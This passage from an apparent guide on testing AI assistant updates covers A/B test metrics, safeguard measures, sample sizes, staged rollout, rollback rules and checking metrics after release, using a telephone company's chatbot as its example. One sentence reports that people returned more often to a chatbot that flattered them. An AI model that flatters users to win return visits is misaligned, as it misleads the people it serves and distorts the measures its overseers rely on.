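A session ends after 30 minutes without activity. Suppose 1,000 users each have ten sessions a month and make two searches per session, for a total of 20,000 searches. A fault that raises searches per session to 2.2 increases the total to 22,000. If the frustrated users later cut back to nine sessions a month, the total falls to 19,800, but a short test would end before that drop.

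The number of users can't serve as the goal, because the company decides how many people see each version. Searches per session should fall if people find answers faster, but they can also fall because people give up. Kohavi and colleagues therefore made sessions per user a key part of Bing's criterion, reasoning that satisfied users come back more often. They count higher revenue as an improvement only if such measures of engagement don't fall.

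That choice suits a search engine, but no measure of behaviour works for every product. The same choice would be wrong for the telephone company, whose satisfied customers have no reason to ask about the same bill again. For a chatbot that gives personal advice, frequent return visits are ambiguous, because people in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were more willing to return to a chatbot that flattered them.

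The telephone company's goal could be the share of customers who don't contact it again about the same problem within a week. Some of them will have given up, so the company should call a random sample to ask whether the problem was solved. Its safeguards could be the same share measured only among customers with faulty lines, the rate of formal complaints, and the share of promised refunds that never arrive. Thumbs ratings could also be a safeguard, but not the goal if the company has trained its model on them.

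Suppose the company gives each version to 25,000 customers for a month, and 70% of them normally need no further contact. It would have an 80% chance of detecting an overall change of about 1.2 percentage points. Among the 2,500 customers in each group with a faulty line, the change would have to be about 3.6 points for the company to have the same chance of detecting it. Testing the safeguards may therefore take longer than testing the goal, or require a larger share of the customers the safeguards are meant to protect.

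Kohavi and colleagues also recommend continuous A/A tests, which give both groups the same version. About 5% of these should show a significant difference at the usual threshold, and a much higher rate suggests a fault in the experiment system. The researchers warn against reading meaning into trends over the first few days, which often arise by chance. The company should fix the test's length beforehand and stop early only if a safeguard fails badly.

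### Rollout, rollback and later checks

A new version can pass an A/B test and still have rare problems. If a serious error occurs once in 10,000 conversations, there is an 8% chance that it won't appear in 25,000. At full scale, it would occur about 50 times a month. Other faults, like Anthropic's routing error in 2025, depend on the live system. The telephone company could therefore release the new version to 10% of customers, then 25%, then 50%, then everyone, with a few days between stages.

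The company should write the rollback rule before the rollout begins. For example, it could restore the old version automatically if repeat contacts about faulty lines are more than three points above normal for two days in a row. A false alarm would do little harm, because customers would only return to a version the company already considered acceptable. Public complaints are too noisy for an automatic rule, but a sudden increase should prompt an investigation the same day.

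Guidance on monitoring AI systems after release is less developed than guidance on testing them beforehand. NIST (2026) reviewed this monitoring through three workshops and a literature review, and found repeated calls for more guidance on methods such as field studies and incident monitoring.

After the release, the company has to check whether its metrics still work, because it used them to help choose the new version. It could collect customers' ratings of 300 answers from the old version and 300 from the new one. If a metric's correlation with the ratings falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

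But the correlation can also fall because all the new answers are good, so a better check is to compare old and new answers that have the same score. Suppose customers rated old answers that scored 0.90 at 4.2 out of 5 on average, but rate new answers with that score at 3.7. The score now overstates quality, and the company should stop using it as a condition for release until it has corrected the problem. A metric built from user feedback needs the same check, since the feedback was about the old version's answers.

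### When there isn't time for every step

A company that releases a new version every few weeks can't run a month-long A/B test for each one. Skipping steps for small changes is risky, though, because the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. Even a single line in a prompt, such as Anthropic's word limit for Claude Code, can have a large effect.

It is safer to cut steps based on how much harm an undetected fault could do and how quickly the company could reverse it. If a new version changes only how the telephone company's assistant explains tariffs, a short A/B test and a slow rollout may be enough. If it can cancel contracts or issue refunds, restoring the old version won't undo what it has already done. In that case, the company should complete the tests before launch even if a competitor releases first.
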